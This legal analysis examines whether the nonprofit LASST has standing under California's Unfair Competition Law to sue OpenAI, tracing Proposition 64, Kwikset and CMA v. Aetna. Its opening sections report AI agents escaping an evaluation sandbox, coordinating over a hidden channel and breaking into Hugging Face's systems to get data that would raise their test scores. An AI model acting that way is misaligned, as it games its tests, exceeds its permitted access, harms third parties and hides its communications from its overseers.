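# LASST's standing to sue OpenAI under California's Unfair Competition Law over the Hugging Face hack

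## The hack, the lawsuit and the question of who may sue

On September 29, 2026, a nonprofit law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, in San Francisco Superior Court. The suit concerns AI agents that OpenAI was testing in July, which entered the computer systems of the company Hugging Face without permission. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task over many steps with little human direction. Hugging Face, which runs an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets, is not a party to the case. LASST is the only plaintiff, although the agents did not break into its computers.

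The group relies on California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which a private plaintiff may use only if it has lost money or property of its own. LASST says it suffered a loss because its staff had to put other work aside to deal with the hack. Whether such a loss is enough is a question of standing, which is the right of a particular plaintiff to bring a particular claim. A court decides that question separately from whether OpenAI broke the law.

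### The break-in of July 2026

OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations, which test how well a model can attack computer systems. The agents were supposed to stay inside a sandbox, a test environment without access to the open internet, but they got out. Hugging Face announced the intrusion before OpenAI did, and attributed it to an autonomous system of AI agents running on a model it could not identify. On July 21, OpenAI said the models were its own, as Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

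LASST's complaint places the main events on July 10 and 11, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). California's attorney general, who has since brought his own case, says the intrusion lasted roughly two and a half days. Both say about 700 agents took part in the attack. A larger group of about 1,200 had been exchanging messages over a hidden channel, and LASST says the attackers wanted data that would help them score better on the test, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*.

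Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports Hugging Face's statement that the intruders reached five customer datasets and that no other customer-facing models, datasets or hosted applications were affected. It also reports OpenAI's statement that the incident did not affect customer data. The two statements are consistent only if OpenAI meant its own customers.

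Little of this is in dispute. OpenAI acknowledged in an August 26 report that experimental models had bypassed their isolation controls and compromised Hugging Face's systems. METR, a research nonprofit, published an independent report the same day, and LASST drew on both reports for much of its complaint. The parties are more likely to argue about what OpenAI knew. LASST alleges that the company took a compromised internal system offline on July 5 and resumed the evaluations on July 7, a few days before the agents reached Hugging Face, which would mean that OpenAI went ahead despite a warning.

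Hugging Face chose to negotiate. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for every execution trace (the step-by-step record of what the agents did) and for computing power worth $100 million. OpenAI had agreed to neither when The Next Web published *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* later that month. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that his group sued because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", was taking no action, which he attributed to "structural reasons".

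### LASST and its lawyers

Whitmer, a commercial litigator with more than 15 years of experience, founded LASST in 2024, according to AIWI's *LASST*, a page for potential whistleblowers at AI companies. The group has a defense fund that pays such whistleblowers' legal costs, and its attorneys advise them free of charge. Its fundraising profile, *Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST)*, says it works through US courts and public advocacy, mainly on catastrophic risks from advanced AI and biotechnology. Its senior counsel, Ben Rashkovich, was previously a staff attorney in the Technology Enforcement Division of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, according to his contributor's page, Tech Policy Press' *Ben Rashkovich*. LASST therefore had its own projects from which an incident could draw staff away, and its claim to standing depends on that.

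LASST represents itself in the suit, with the law firm Gerstein Harrow as co-counsel. The defendants are OpenAI Group PBC, the public benefit corporation that runs the business, and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls it.

### The complaint

The UCL begins at section 17200 of California's Business and Professions Code. Despite the law's name, a plaintiff need not compete with the business it sues. The statute covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent practices, which lawyers call its three "prongs", and a plaintiff needs to establish only one. A practice is unlawful if it breaches some other law, so a plaintiff can use the UCL to enforce that law. A practice may be unfair even if no other law forbids it, which leaves judges much more to decide. A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public.

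LASST sues under the Unfair Competition Law's unlawful and unfair prongs. Under the unlawful prong, it alleges that OpenAI breached the state's anti-hacking law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA). In its complaint, LASST says the company "straightforwardly violated California law", as quoted in Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. Under the unfair prong, it objects to what it calls OpenAI's "insistence on externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making", as quoted in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). To externalize a harm is to let it fall on people other than those who choose and profit from the activity that causes it.

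LASST tries to prevent OpenAI from blaming its agents for the hacking by citing a California statute in force since January 1, 2026. The statute bars a defendant who developed or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents," the group wrote in the complaint. CNBC reported that the case appears to be the first public attempt to hold an AI developer liable for harm done by its own rogue systems, as Constantin noted.

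LASST seeks court orders and its legal fees. It does not ask for damages, which the UCL does not allow. A private plaintiff can obtain an injunction or the return of money or property, but no other compensation. One injunction would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" any computer system without authorization, whether directly or through agents that it develops, deploys or uses. Another would bar it from "engaging in unlawful or unfair business practices". Lotz quotes a third, which would bar any unfair practice "that threatens serious harm on the public".

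These requests differ in reach. An order against unauthorized access would largely repeat what the anti-hacking law already forbids, although it would let LASST go back to the judge instead of to a prosecutor if agents broke out again. The wording about unfair practices could reach much further into how OpenAI builds and tests its models, which seems to be what Whitmer wants. He told Lotz he hoped an injunction would push OpenAI and the rest of the industry to change their development processes.

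To have standing, LASST must show that it lost money or property because of OpenAI's conduct, even though it is not asking for any money.

### OpenAI's reply and the state of the case

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, called the Hugging Face hack "a serious incident" and said the company had taken a series of actions in response. He also said the lawsuit was "completely without merit". The statement, which WIRED and CNBC both carried, included no reasons. OpenAI may believe that it broke no law, that LASST has no standing to sue, or both.

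A defendant would usually explain such a view in a demurrer, a motion arguing that a complaint fails even if every fact in it is true. News coverage up to early December 2026 mentions no demurrer in the LASST case and no ruling on the group's standing. California gives a defendant 30 days from service of the complaint to respond, and extensions are common. Reporters seldom write about routine filings, so OpenAI may already have set out its reasons in papers the press has not covered.

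Two related suits have reached the same court. On November 12 four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business, and asked a judge to halt development of the most advanced AI models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the Hugging Face hack and lists Whitmer and Jason Harrow of Gerstein Harrow among the plaintiffs' lawyers. LASST is counsel in that case, not a plaintiff. As private parties suing under the UCL, the four groups will also have to show losses of their own, so a ruling on LASST's standing would closely interest them. By mid-November no court had ruled in the case and no defendant had responded, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

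Four days later California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the same two OpenAI entities that LASST had named. His case is also based on the Hugging Face hack and the UCL, and adds a claim of public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that a whole community shares. He also accuses OpenAI of deceiving the public. He says the company acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. Xinhua reports that he is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, restitution and the surrender of profits.

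OpenAI answered Bonta at more length than it had answered LASST. Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. This response doesn't bear on who may sue, which is hardly at issue in Bonta's case because the UCL lets the attorney general sue on the public's behalf without having lost anything.

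LASST's standing matters somewhat less now that the attorney general has sued. Before November 16, dismissing LASST's case might have meant that no California court would examine the hack under the UCL. Now a court probably will, whatever happens to LASST, unless the state settles first. Standing still matters because it decides whether a private group can bring such a case when the state does not, or continue its own case if the state accepts terms the group thinks are too weak.

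### Standing and the merits

If Hugging Face had sued, hardly anyone would have questioned whether it was a proper plaintiff, because strangers' software had entered its servers and reached its customers' data, and its engineers had to find out what had happened. It could still have lost on the merits, the part of a case that concerns what the defendant did and whether the law forbade it. For instance, it might have failed to prove that OpenAI "knowingly" caused the access.

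A court could dismiss LASST's case even if LASST is right about everything OpenAI did in July, because the agents did nothing to LASST directly and its only connection with the hack is the work it chose to do afterward. A ruling on standing, whichever way it went, would not decide whether OpenAI broke the law.

The standing rule limits private lawsuits to people who have something of their own at stake. Without it, a statute as broad as the UCL would let anyone sue a business over a practice that never affected them, and the business might pay to settle a weak claim because fighting it would cost more. But a direct victim may have commercial reasons not to sue, or may prefer to bargain in private, as Hugging Face did. The rule can then leave only a public prosecutor to bring the claim.

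A judge may have to consider LASST's standing more than once. On a demurrer, the judge takes the group's factual allegations as true and decides only whether the staff time they describe can count as lost money or property. If the complaint survives, LASST will later have to prove that the work took place, that OpenAI's conduct caused it, and that the group lost something by doing it.

LASST says it can sue because the hack cost it "dozens of hours of work". It alleges that its staff put other projects aside to explain the hack to regulators, nonprofits and the public. In this type of claim, which lawyers call diverted-resource standing, an organization points to staff time or money it moved from other work to respond to the defendant's conduct.

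## What a private plaintiff must have lost

Section 17204 of the Unfair Competition Law allows suits by the attorney general, district attorneys and, under various conditions, the lawyers of counties and large cities. It lets a private person sue only if they have an "injury in fact" and have also "lost money or property as a result of" the unfair competition, according to the current text in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17204*.

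"Injury in fact," a term from federal constitutional law, means a harm that is concrete, affects the plaintiff personally, and has happened or is about to happen. The harm need not be financial; even losing the chance to watch an animal species can qualify. "Lost money or property" is narrower because it requires economic harm. "As a result of" means the defendant's conduct must have caused the loss, so a plaintiff who lost money for an unrelated reason cannot sue.

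California voters added all of these words in 2004, through a ballot measure called Proposition 64.

### The rule before 2004

Until then, a plaintiff did not need to have been injured. The former section 17204 allowed a suit by anyone "acting for the interests of itself, its members or the general public", so LASST could have sued OpenAI just because it objected to the hack. No other consumer protection law in the United States let people sue without having been harmed themselves, according to California Healthline's *Health Insurers, Consumer Advocates Debate Proposition 64*.

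Businesses complained that lawyers used this freedom to extract settlements. The Los Angeles Times' *Business Owners Rally Around Initiative to Limit Lawsuits* gives the example of Ben Mendoza Jr., whose family ran an auto body shop in Santa Ana. Defeating a lawsuit cost the family $10,000, roughly $8,000 more than the opposing law firm had wanted to settle.

The complaint in the preamble to Proposition 64 was about private lawyers who sued to generate fees, who had no injured client, or whose clients had never used the defendant's product, seen its advertising or dealt with it in any other way.

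Opponents thought the measure would also stop useful lawsuits. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *We Oppose Calif. Proposition 64* pointed out that the old rule let nonprofits act for consumers who might not want to come forward themselves. According to Consumer Watchdog, Jamie Court, a consumer advocate who fought the measure, said big business spent $16 million on the campaign and opponents spent a little over $3 million.

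Voters approved the measure by 6,571,694 to 4,578,725, or 59% to 41%, according to a law school archive's entry for *Proposition 64* (2004). Since then, only government lawyers have been able to sue on behalf of the general public, as the state's Legislative Analyst's Office (2003) had said would happen. A private plaintiff can still ask for an injunction that also protects the public, but only if the plaintiff has already lost something.

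### What counts as a loss

The leading case on the new wording began in 2000, when James Benson sued Kwikset Corporation for labeling partly foreign-made locksets "Made in U.S.A." After a trial, the judge found that more than two dozen products either contained screws or pins from Taiwan or had been partly assembled in Mexico. The judge forbade the labels but refused to order refunds for consumers. Both sides appealed, and while the appeals were pending, voters passed Proposition 64. The California Supreme Court held that the measure applied to pending cases, so Benson now had to show a loss, which the law had not required when he sued.

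Benson and three other buyers filed a new complaint, alleging that they had read and believed the labels and would not have bought the locksets otherwise. They asked only for an injunction. The Court of Appeal ordered the trial judge to dismiss the case. It reasoned that the buyers had received locksets for their money and had not alleged that the locksets were overpriced or defective.

The California Supreme Court reversed that decision by five votes to two in *Kwikset Corp. v. Superior Court* (2011). Justice Werdegar's majority opinion reduced the statute to a two-step test, under which the plaintiff must show an economic loss and then show that the unfair practice at issue caused it. Because an economic loss is itself a kind of injury in fact, a plaintiff who proves the loss usually needs to prove nothing more about injury.

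It is less obvious that Benson had lost any money. Suppose a lockset costs $20. Someone who buys it believing it is American must value an American lockset at more than $20. If they would have refused it with an honest label, the lockset they took home is worth less than $20 to them, say $15. The false label has cost them $5, even if the lock works perfectly and other customers would pay full price for it. Justice Werdegar treated this difference as an economic injury. She compared the lockset to nonkosher meat sold as kosher, which may be just as nutritious but is worthless to an observant Jew.

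The majority gave a non-exhaustive list of other ways to lose money or property. A plaintiff may pay more or receive less in a transaction than they otherwise would have, own something that falls in value, or fail to receive money they have a claim to. They may also have to give up money or property in a transaction that would otherwise have been unnecessary. LASST's staff time looks most like this last kind of loss, though nobody required the group to do the work.

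The loss can be very small. Justice Werdegar reasoned that Proposition 64 restricted the kind of harm that counts but did not raise the amount, so an "identifiable trifle" is enough, as it is in federal court. Elsewhere the opinion requires a loss in a "nontrivial amount", which is a slightly different standard, but the difference seems to have drawn little attention. A footnote quotes the legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis: "the trifle is the basis for standing and the principle supplies the motivation". Caring far more about the principle than the money therefore does not put plaintiffs like LASST at a disadvantage.

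A year later, the California Legislature's *AB 2599* (2012) proposed raising the threshold to at least $500 in damages for each plaintiff, adjusted for inflation. It would have taken effect only if voters approved it. Section 17204 has no such minimum today. LASST might have met one anyway if staff time counts as a loss, since even 24 hours of work at $25 an hour comes to $600. The amount is unlikely to matter much, because LASST's difficulty is the kind of loss it alleges.

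### What must have caused it

Benson accused Kwikset of deceiving customers. Because a false label deceives only buyers who believe it, the majority required the buyers to show that they had relied on the label. The label did not have to be their only reason for buying, or even the decisive one. But someone who suspects that a label is false and buys the product in order to sue has not relied on the label and has no standing.

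LASST does not say that OpenAI deceived it, so reliance has little to do with its claim. Justice Werdegar expressly left open what a plaintiff must show about causation in cases that don't involve deception. The words "as a result of" still require some causal connection between the practice and the loss, and OpenAI will probably argue that LASST's staff worked on the hack because LASST decided they should.

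### Why the defendant need not have gained

Several lower courts had read the statute to also require a loss that a court could reverse through restitution, which means making the defendant give back what it took. If that view had survived, LASST's case would probably have ended quickly. LASST says it lost staff time, but OpenAI received none of it and has nothing to return.

The majority in *Kwikset* rejected the condition. Standing under section 17204 depends on what the plaintiff lost, and a plaintiff can lose something that the defendant never gains. Justice Werdegar cited an earlier case in which animal rights protesters had vandalized a plaintiff's home and car. The plaintiff had clearly lost property, although the protesters gained nothing from the damage. She also noted that injunctions are the main remedy under the Unfair Competition Law and restitution a secondary one. It would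 be odd if a plaintiff had to qualify for restitution to get an injunction. A plaintiff who seeks only an injunction, as Benson did and LASST does, must therefore show a loss but need not show that it is eligible for restitution.

### The dissent

Justice Chin, joined by Justice Corrigan, thought the majority had weakened what the voters enacted. The statute requires both injury in fact and lost money or property, and Chin accused the majority of merging the two into a single, easier requirement. He argued that people have not "lost" money merely because they no longer have it, since otherwise every purchase would be a loss. He would have required an actual, measurable loss, such as an overcharge, and thought the buyers had shown only that they would have preferred a different lock.

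Justice Werdegar replied that the requirements remained distinct. Proof of an economic loss will generally prove an injury in fact, but many injuries are not economic. That seems logically right, but it doesn't fully answer Chin's complaint that the majority accepted too much as an economic loss.

In dissent, Chin pointed out that supporters of Proposition 64 had put Benson's lawsuit on their campaign website as an example of the "shakedown" suits they wanted to stop. He conceded that the website was not official voter material, and it is hard to know how many voters saw it. The majority relied on the measure's preamble, which criticized suits by plaintiffs who had never dealt with the defendant. The preamble did not mention deceived customers.

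That reading of the preamble helped Benson, who had bought Kwikset's locks, but it helps LASST less because its claim does not arise from buying anything from OpenAI. Still, Justice Evans explained in *Cal. Medical Assn. v. Aetna Health of Cal., Inc.* (2023) that the preamble does not add a separate requirement. Chin's narrower view of loss would be a bigger obstacle, because LASST would presumably have paid its staff the same salaries if the hack had never happened. But Chin was in the minority, and a trial judge in San Francisco has to follow the majority.

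### Whose loss counts

An organization that has suffered no injury might try to rely on someone else's. Two labor unions tried this in a case that the California Supreme Court decided in 2009. They and 17 individual plaintiffs sued three transit companies for failing to provide the meal and rest breaks that state labor rules required, seeking about $10.6 million in unpaid wages, among other things. The unions conceded that they had suffered no injury themselves, but more than 150 current and former employees had assigned their claims to the unions, which transferred the right to sue.

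In *Amalgamated Transit Union, Local 1756, AFL-CIO v. Superior Court* (2009), Justice Kennard wrote that an assignment could not give the unions standing. People can generally assign a claim orally and without payment. If an assignment were enough for standing, a plaintiff with no injury could get around the voters' requirement by finding a victim willing to assign a claim.

The unions also relied on associational standing, a federal doctrine that lets an organization sue on behalf of members who could have sued for themselves. Justice Kennard held that Proposition 64 had not brought this doctrine into the Unfair Competition Law. Federal courts use it when the organization has no injury of its own, but under section 17204 a plaintiff without an injury cannot sue.

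LASST therefore cannot rely on what happened to Hugging Face, even if Hugging Face assigns its claim to LASST. Recruiting Hugging Face, or one of the customers whose data the agents reached, as a member would not help either.

The ruling does not prevent an organization from suing over its own loss. Justice Werdegar, who agreed with the result, wrote separately that she did not understand the majority to be deciding that question. The unions had given up that argument by conceding that they were uninjured, a concession LASST has avoided making.

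### Four possible plaintiffs

After *Kwikset*, a shopper who buys a padlock because its packaging falsely describes it as American-made clearly has standing. The shopper paid more than the padlock was actually worth to them, which is both an injury in fact and a loss of money, and they did so because they believed the packaging.

A citizen who is outraged after reading about the Hugging Face hack has a much weaker claim. OpenAI's conduct may well have caused the anger, but disapproving of what a company did to someone else is not a concrete, personal injury. The citizen has also lost no money or property. Before 2004, a private plaintiff could sue under the Unfair Competition Law without showing either an injury or such a loss.

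Suppose an intruder breaks into a company's server and the company pays a security firm to remove the intruder. The intrusion is an injury in fact, and the security firm's bill is lost money that the company would not have owed without the break-in. It does not matter that the intruder gained nothing from the bill. Hugging Face would be in the same position if it had such costs.

The hardest case is a nonprofit that reads the same news as the outraged citizen and has its paid staff spend a week responding. Unlike the citizen, the group can point to something of value it used up, its staff's time. But it would have paid those salaries anyway, so it isn't clear that it "lost" money, and a court might doubt that work the group chose to do counts as an injury. The phrase "as a result of" is also a problem because, although the break-in prompted the work, no one at the group had to clean up a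 server, and its director could have kept the staff on their existing work.

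## How diverted staff time came to count as a loss

The California Supreme Court considered a nonprofit in much this position in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc.* On July 17, 2023, it ruled that an organization can have standing under the Unfair Competition Law if it moved salaried staff from other work to oppose a business practice. Justice Evans wrote for all seven justices, including Justice Corrigan, who had joined the dissent in *Kwikset*. LASST's claim to standing relies on this ruling.

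### Aetna's policy and the doctors' association

For some of its plans, the health insurer Aetna contracts with a network of doctors who treat patients at agreed rates. Those doctors can refer patients to someone outside the network, but the patient may pay more of the cost. In 2009 Aetna introduced a "Network Intervention Policy" to reduce such referrals. It would first warn and educate network doctors who kept sending patients elsewhere, and could then take further action. It threatened to drop some doctors from the network.

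Aetna said it only wanted to encourage doctors to use the network where their judgment allowed. It also said some doctors had been referring patients to facilities where they had a financial interest. The California Medical Association (CMA) thought the policy interfered with doctors' medical judgment. The Supreme Court took no position on who was right.

CMA is a nonprofit founded in 1856, with more than 37,000 member physicians by its own count. It lobbies, litigates and educates on their behalf, and its stated mission includes protecting public health. Aetna's policy applied to individual doctors, not to the association, which learned of it from members in 2010.

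CMA's general counsel estimated that its staff then spent 200 to 250 hours responding to Aetna's policy, or about five or six weeks' work for one person. They investigated the policy to advise doctors and the public, hoping to avoid a lawsuit. They wrote and publicized a three-page guide for members on dealing with it. They also took up individual doctors' cases with Aetna and wrote to two state regulators, the Department of Insurance and the Department of Managed Health Care, asking them to act. The general counsel said staff would otherwise have spent at least some of this time on other services for members.

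In July 2012 CMA sued Aetna under the unlawful and unfair prongs of the UCL, asking for an injunction against the policy. Aetna argued that CMA had lost no money or property and moved for summary judgment, which a judge grants when the evidence leaves nothing for a trial to decide. The trial judge agreed with Aetna, relying on the California Supreme Court's 2009 ruling that two transit unions could not sue over their members' losses.

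The Court of Appeal affirmed in 2021. It regarded the staff's work as typical of what CMA did for its members, and doubted that an association could lose anything by doing its ordinary job. If such work counted as a loss, the court reasoned, any group that advocated for its members could sue over their injuries, which Proposition 64 was meant to prevent.

### The foie gras case

Another panel of the same court had reached a different result six years earlier. In 2004 California passed a law banning the sale of foie gras made by force-feeding birds, and the ban took effect in July 2012. The Animal Legal Defense Fund, a nonprofit that had campaigned for the ban, then paid an investigator to dine three times at La Toque, a Napa restaurant whose head chef, Kenneth Frank, publicly opposed the law. Each time, staff told the investigator he would receive foie gras if he ordered an expensive tasting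 menu. Twice they described it as a gift from the chef.

The fund's lawyers spent at least three months trying to persuade the Napa authorities to enforce the ban. The city attorney declined, and the fund sued Frank and the restaurant's owner for an injunction under the UCL. The defendants said serving foie gras was a form of protest and asked the judge to strike the case under a state law that protects free speech from meritless lawsuits. To defeat that motion, the fund only had to present evidence that would be enough to win if a court believed it.

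In *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. LT Napa Partners LLC* (2015), the fund's executive director, Stephen Wells, stated that paid staff had put other projects aside to analyze an investigator's findings and press the authorities to act. He said the fund had therefore postponed efforts to reach new audiences. Justice Simons held that this evidence was enough to support standing at that stage.

The defendants had argued that spending resources on litigation could not injure the fund, because it existed to do that. Simons replied that work can fully fit an organization's mission and still take staff away from something else. It did not matter that the fund had chosen to respond, as long as it had spent the resources to counteract the alleged misconduct rather than in anticipation of a lawsuit.

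In an earlier case, a women's rights advocate accused skin cream sellers of breaking marketing laws. She acknowledged buying their creams to qualify as a plaintiff, and she had no standing because she had spent the money only to sue. The fund's work with the Napa authorities, by contrast, might have made a lawsuit unnecessary. Simons decided only that the fund had presented enough evidence of this to continue, not that it would ultimately prove it.

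Business groups and their allies objected. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the California Supreme Court to depublish the decision, which would have prevented lawyers from citing it as precedent (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. LT Napa Partners*, 2015). Pacific Legal Foundation (2015), a conservative public interest law firm, complained in a letter to the court that the decision extended standing to almost anyone offended by a violation of the law. The foundation had benefited from a similar theory in 1981, when a federal appeals court thought it "only natural" that the foundation had stepped up its efforts in response to a policy it opposed.

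The Supreme Court denied the requests for review and depublication in June 2015. The decision therefore remained citable, though the denial did not mean the court agreed with Simons.

The panel that ruled against CMA in 2021 therefore had to explain why the doctors' group should lose when the animal advocacy fund had won. It said the fund, unlike CMA, had not been helping members deal with their own losses. On that view, having members whom the defendant had harmed could weaken a group's case. According to the appellate law firm GMSR, the Supreme Court agreed in July 2021 to hear CMA's appeal, and one question it took up was whether standing depends on having injured members.

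### The conditions for standing

Evans stated the new rule in a single sentence. Divided into its parts, it requires the following:

1. The organization has a bona fide (genuine) mission that already existed.
2. It perceives a business practice as unfair competition, and the practice threatens that mission.
3. It incurs costs to respond.
4. Those costs are independent of UCL litigation and of preparations for it.

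An organization that meets these conditions has both suffered an injury in fact and lost money or property as a result of the practice. It does not need to be the defendant's customer, to have been billed by an outside contractor, or to have members who were harmed.

The word "perceived" keeps standing separate from the merits, so CMA could sue without first proving that Aetna's policy was unlawful. The opinion is less clear about whether the threat to the mission must be real. Evans wrote that a plaintiff must show that the defendant's actions "have posed a threat" to its mission, but elsewhere she referred to a "perceived threat" and described the danger as it appeared "in CMA's view". The difference hardly mattered for CMA, whose members Aetna was threatening to drop from its network. It could matter if a group sincerely believed that a practice endangered its work but a judge did not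 see how.

### Why salaried time is money

CMA would have paid its employees the same salaries even if Aetna had never adopted the policy. The most intuitive objection to calling their time a loss is therefore that the policy left CMA with no less money.

Evans accepted that CMA might have had no extra expenses, but thought the diversion of its staff time was still a loss. Because an organization's resources are limited, the hours for a new project must come from an existing project or from additional staff. Suppose an association pays an employee $2,000 a week and has asked her to spend this week writing a guide to medical billing. If she spends the week responding to an insurer's new policy instead, the association still pays her $2,000, but it must pay for another week of work to get the guide.

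Courts in other kinds of cases had already treated similar staff time as a compensable loss. Evans cited a 1982 federal decision that let a company recover the cost of salaried employees who had supervised a defective computer system. In a 1994 Massachusetts case, the court said damages should have included the hours a company's employees wasted trying to make such a system work.

CMA got something for its staff time, since the staff were defending doctors against an insurer, which is presumably one reason doctors join the association. Evans wrote that a plaintiff can suffer an economic loss even if it gets something in return. The buyers in *Kwikset* had standing even though they had received working locks. In another case, pharmacies had standing to sue drug manufacturers over inflated prices even though the pharmacies could pass the extra cost on to their customers.

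Evans called these cases only "loosely analogous", which seems fair. The lock buyers would not have bought the locks if they had known the truth, while CMA knew what it was getting and thought it worth the staff's time. But CMA was still worse off than if Aetna had never adopted the policy, because it would then have had the benefit of its other projects and no need to respond.

She also fitted the case into a category listed in *Kwikset*, in which a plaintiff has to enter a costly and otherwise unnecessary transaction. This is a stretch, since few people would call reassigning an employee a "transaction". The poor fit matters little, however, because the *Kwikset* list was never meant to be complete.

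An organization can get past summary judgment without precise records such as timesheets, although they may be useful at trial. Aetna wanted the court to disregard the estimate by CMA's general counsel because of two employees' sworn testimony. One knew of no database that tracked the cost of responding to particular members' inquiries, and the other said CMA was still trying to work out what it had spent. Evans saw no contradiction between that testimony and the later estimate.

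The ruling covers only organizations that divert paid staff. Aetna had cited earlier decisions, including one about a data breach at Sony's gaming business, in which courts found that people who spent unpaid time dealing with a problem had not lost money or property. Evans distinguished those cases and did not address when an individual would have standing.

### Whose loss it was

The Court of Appeal had worried that CMA was suing over its members' injuries. Evans thought the court had confused two losses. A doctor whom Aetna dropped from its network might lose patients and income, while CMA lost the use of its employees' time. That was CMA's own loss even if the employees had spent the time helping the doctor.

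The transit unions' case did not bar CMA's suit because the unions had claimed no loss of their own. CMA also believed that restricting referrals could harm patients, not only its members. Evans found that a group with members can sue over a threat to its mission, as the Animal Legal Defense Fund had, whether or not the practice also harms those members.

She also found support in federal cases, because the voters had taken the term "injury in fact" from federal law, and federal courts had accepted diverted resources as an injury since at least 1982.

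### Why a voluntary response can still count

Section 17204 required CMA to show that it had lost its staff's time "as a result of" Aetna's policy. Aetna argued that CMA had lost the time because it chose to respond, since nobody had forced it to write a guide or contact regulators. If someone dislikes a company's policy and spends money campaigning against it, Aetna said, the decision to campaign breaks the chain of causation between the policy and the expense.

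Aetna based this argument on proximate cause, a rule from injury law that limits liability to consequences connected closely enough to the defendant's conduct. CMA replied that it should only have to show that it would not have spent the time without the policy, and that it could meet the stricter rule anyway.

Evans doubted that the stricter rule applied. Neither the statute nor the court's earlier decisions mentioned it, and courts had developed it for careless acts, which are not much like the practices the UCL covers. But she left the question open because CMA would have met the stricter rule too. Under the law of proximate cause, a later event breaks the chain of causation only if it is independent of what the defendant did and the defendant could not have foreseen it. Aetna could easily have foreseen that doctors it threatened would turn to the state's most prominent physicians' association,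 and that the association would try to help them.

This part of the reasoning relies heavily on CMA's relationship with the doctors. Someone who threatens a union's members can expect the union to respond. It is harder to say which organizations a company should expect to respond when the people it harms belong to none of them, and the opinion gives little guidance on that.

Aetna also relied on a 2015 Court of Appeal decision called *Two Jinn*. A licensed bail agency had sued an unlicensed company for allegedly providing bail services illegally. The agency said it had incurred significant costs investigating the company, but its general counsel conceded that the investigation was a "pre-litigation" activity. The court found that the agency had investigated to gather evidence for its lawsuit, and that the company's conduct had not otherwise caused it an economic loss. Aetna argued that CMA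 was in the same position because it had spent its own money opposing a policy that did not affect it.

CMA accepted the principles behind the bail agency's defeat but said that they did not apply to it, and Evans agreed. An organization cannot create an injury by spending money to fix a problem that would not otherwise affect it. It must face a threat to its mission and devote resources to reducing that threat. Evans thought CMA had a "natural stake" in the dispute because it had long worked on insurers' interference in medical decisions.

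Money spent on the lawsuit itself cannot count either, because then anyone could acquire standing by hiring a lawyer and suing. It helped CMA that it had begun responding to the policy about two years before it sued, and that its staff had advised doctors, informed patients and written to regulators, all of which could have reduced the harm without a private lawsuit. Evans said the evidence showed that "some or all" of this work was independent of the case. A plaintiff presumably does not need to prove that every hour was, since even a trifling economic loss is enough under *Kwikset*.

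Aetna pointed out that one federal appeals court had refused to find standing where a law threatened only an organization's "pure issue-advocacy". Evans noted in a footnote that the same court had later questioned whether advocacy can be separated from an organization's other work, and had left the question open. She did not settle it for California either. CMA's complaint, she wrote, was that the policy threatened its service to its members, the profession and public health, not that Aetna had made it harder to lobby on an abstract issue. A group that mainly tries to influence public policy may therefore face an argument that CMA avoided.

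### Why Proposition 64 does not forbid the result

Evans acknowledged that section 17204 does not explicitly endorse standing based on diverted resources, but she found the theory consistent with the text. Aetna argued that the voters could not have wanted such standing, citing the preamble's passage on clients without any "business dealing" with the defendant. The Supreme Court had said in *Kwikset* (2011) that one apparent purpose of the measure was to remove standing from people without such dealings. CMA did not compete with Aetna or buy its insurance, and the policy did not apply to it. Aetna argued that, under *Kwikset*, CMA was the kind of plaintiff the voters had tried to keep out.

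This was probably Aetna's best argument, because it relied on the court's own words as well as the preamble's. Evans answered that the plaintiffs in *Kwikset* had dealt with the defendant, so the court had not needed to decide whether a plaintiff must have done so. The court had based its ruling on the text of section 17204. The measure's sponsors used the preamble to tell voters why they wanted limits on who could sue, but the limits are in that section, which does not require business dealings. A federal appeals court had read the measure the same way in 2011.

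Her answer is a convincing reading of the statute, because the drafters could easily have required business dealings but instead required an injury and a loss of money or property. It is less certain that many voters in 2004 would have expected a nonprofit's diverted staff time to meet that requirement.

Aetna also warned that the theory would be easy to abuse. It imagined a group called "Californians for Fair Competition", with a mission broad enough to cover almost any UCL case. After briefly advocating against a business, the group could claim to have diverted resources and sue. The US Chamber of Commerce gave the example of a lawyer who wanted to sue travel agencies for leaving license details off their websites. The lawyer could found a group to promote transparency in the travel industry, hire one employee, and a few weeks later "divert" that employee to writing letters to the agencies.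 Uninjured plaintiffs, whom voters had barred from suing in 2004, could then sue again with little extra effort.

Evans thought such groups would have trouble meeting the conditions, because they would have to show that they sincerely pursued a mission apart from suing people and had not taken up the issue just to acquire standing. If a group's mission makes no sense outside UCL litigation, it is hard to say what other work its staff would have been doing. But CMA had existed for more than a century and a half before Aetna adopted its policy.

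However, she said only that the imagined groups "might well have difficulty" and that it was "far from clear" that a short burst of advocacy would be enough, not that they would always lose. The protection against abuse therefore depends on judges examining an organization's history and motives. This should work well enough against a group that a lawyer founded last month, but it does less to limit an established organization with a broad mission and a real program of work, which may regard many different business practices as threats.

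### What CMA still had to prove

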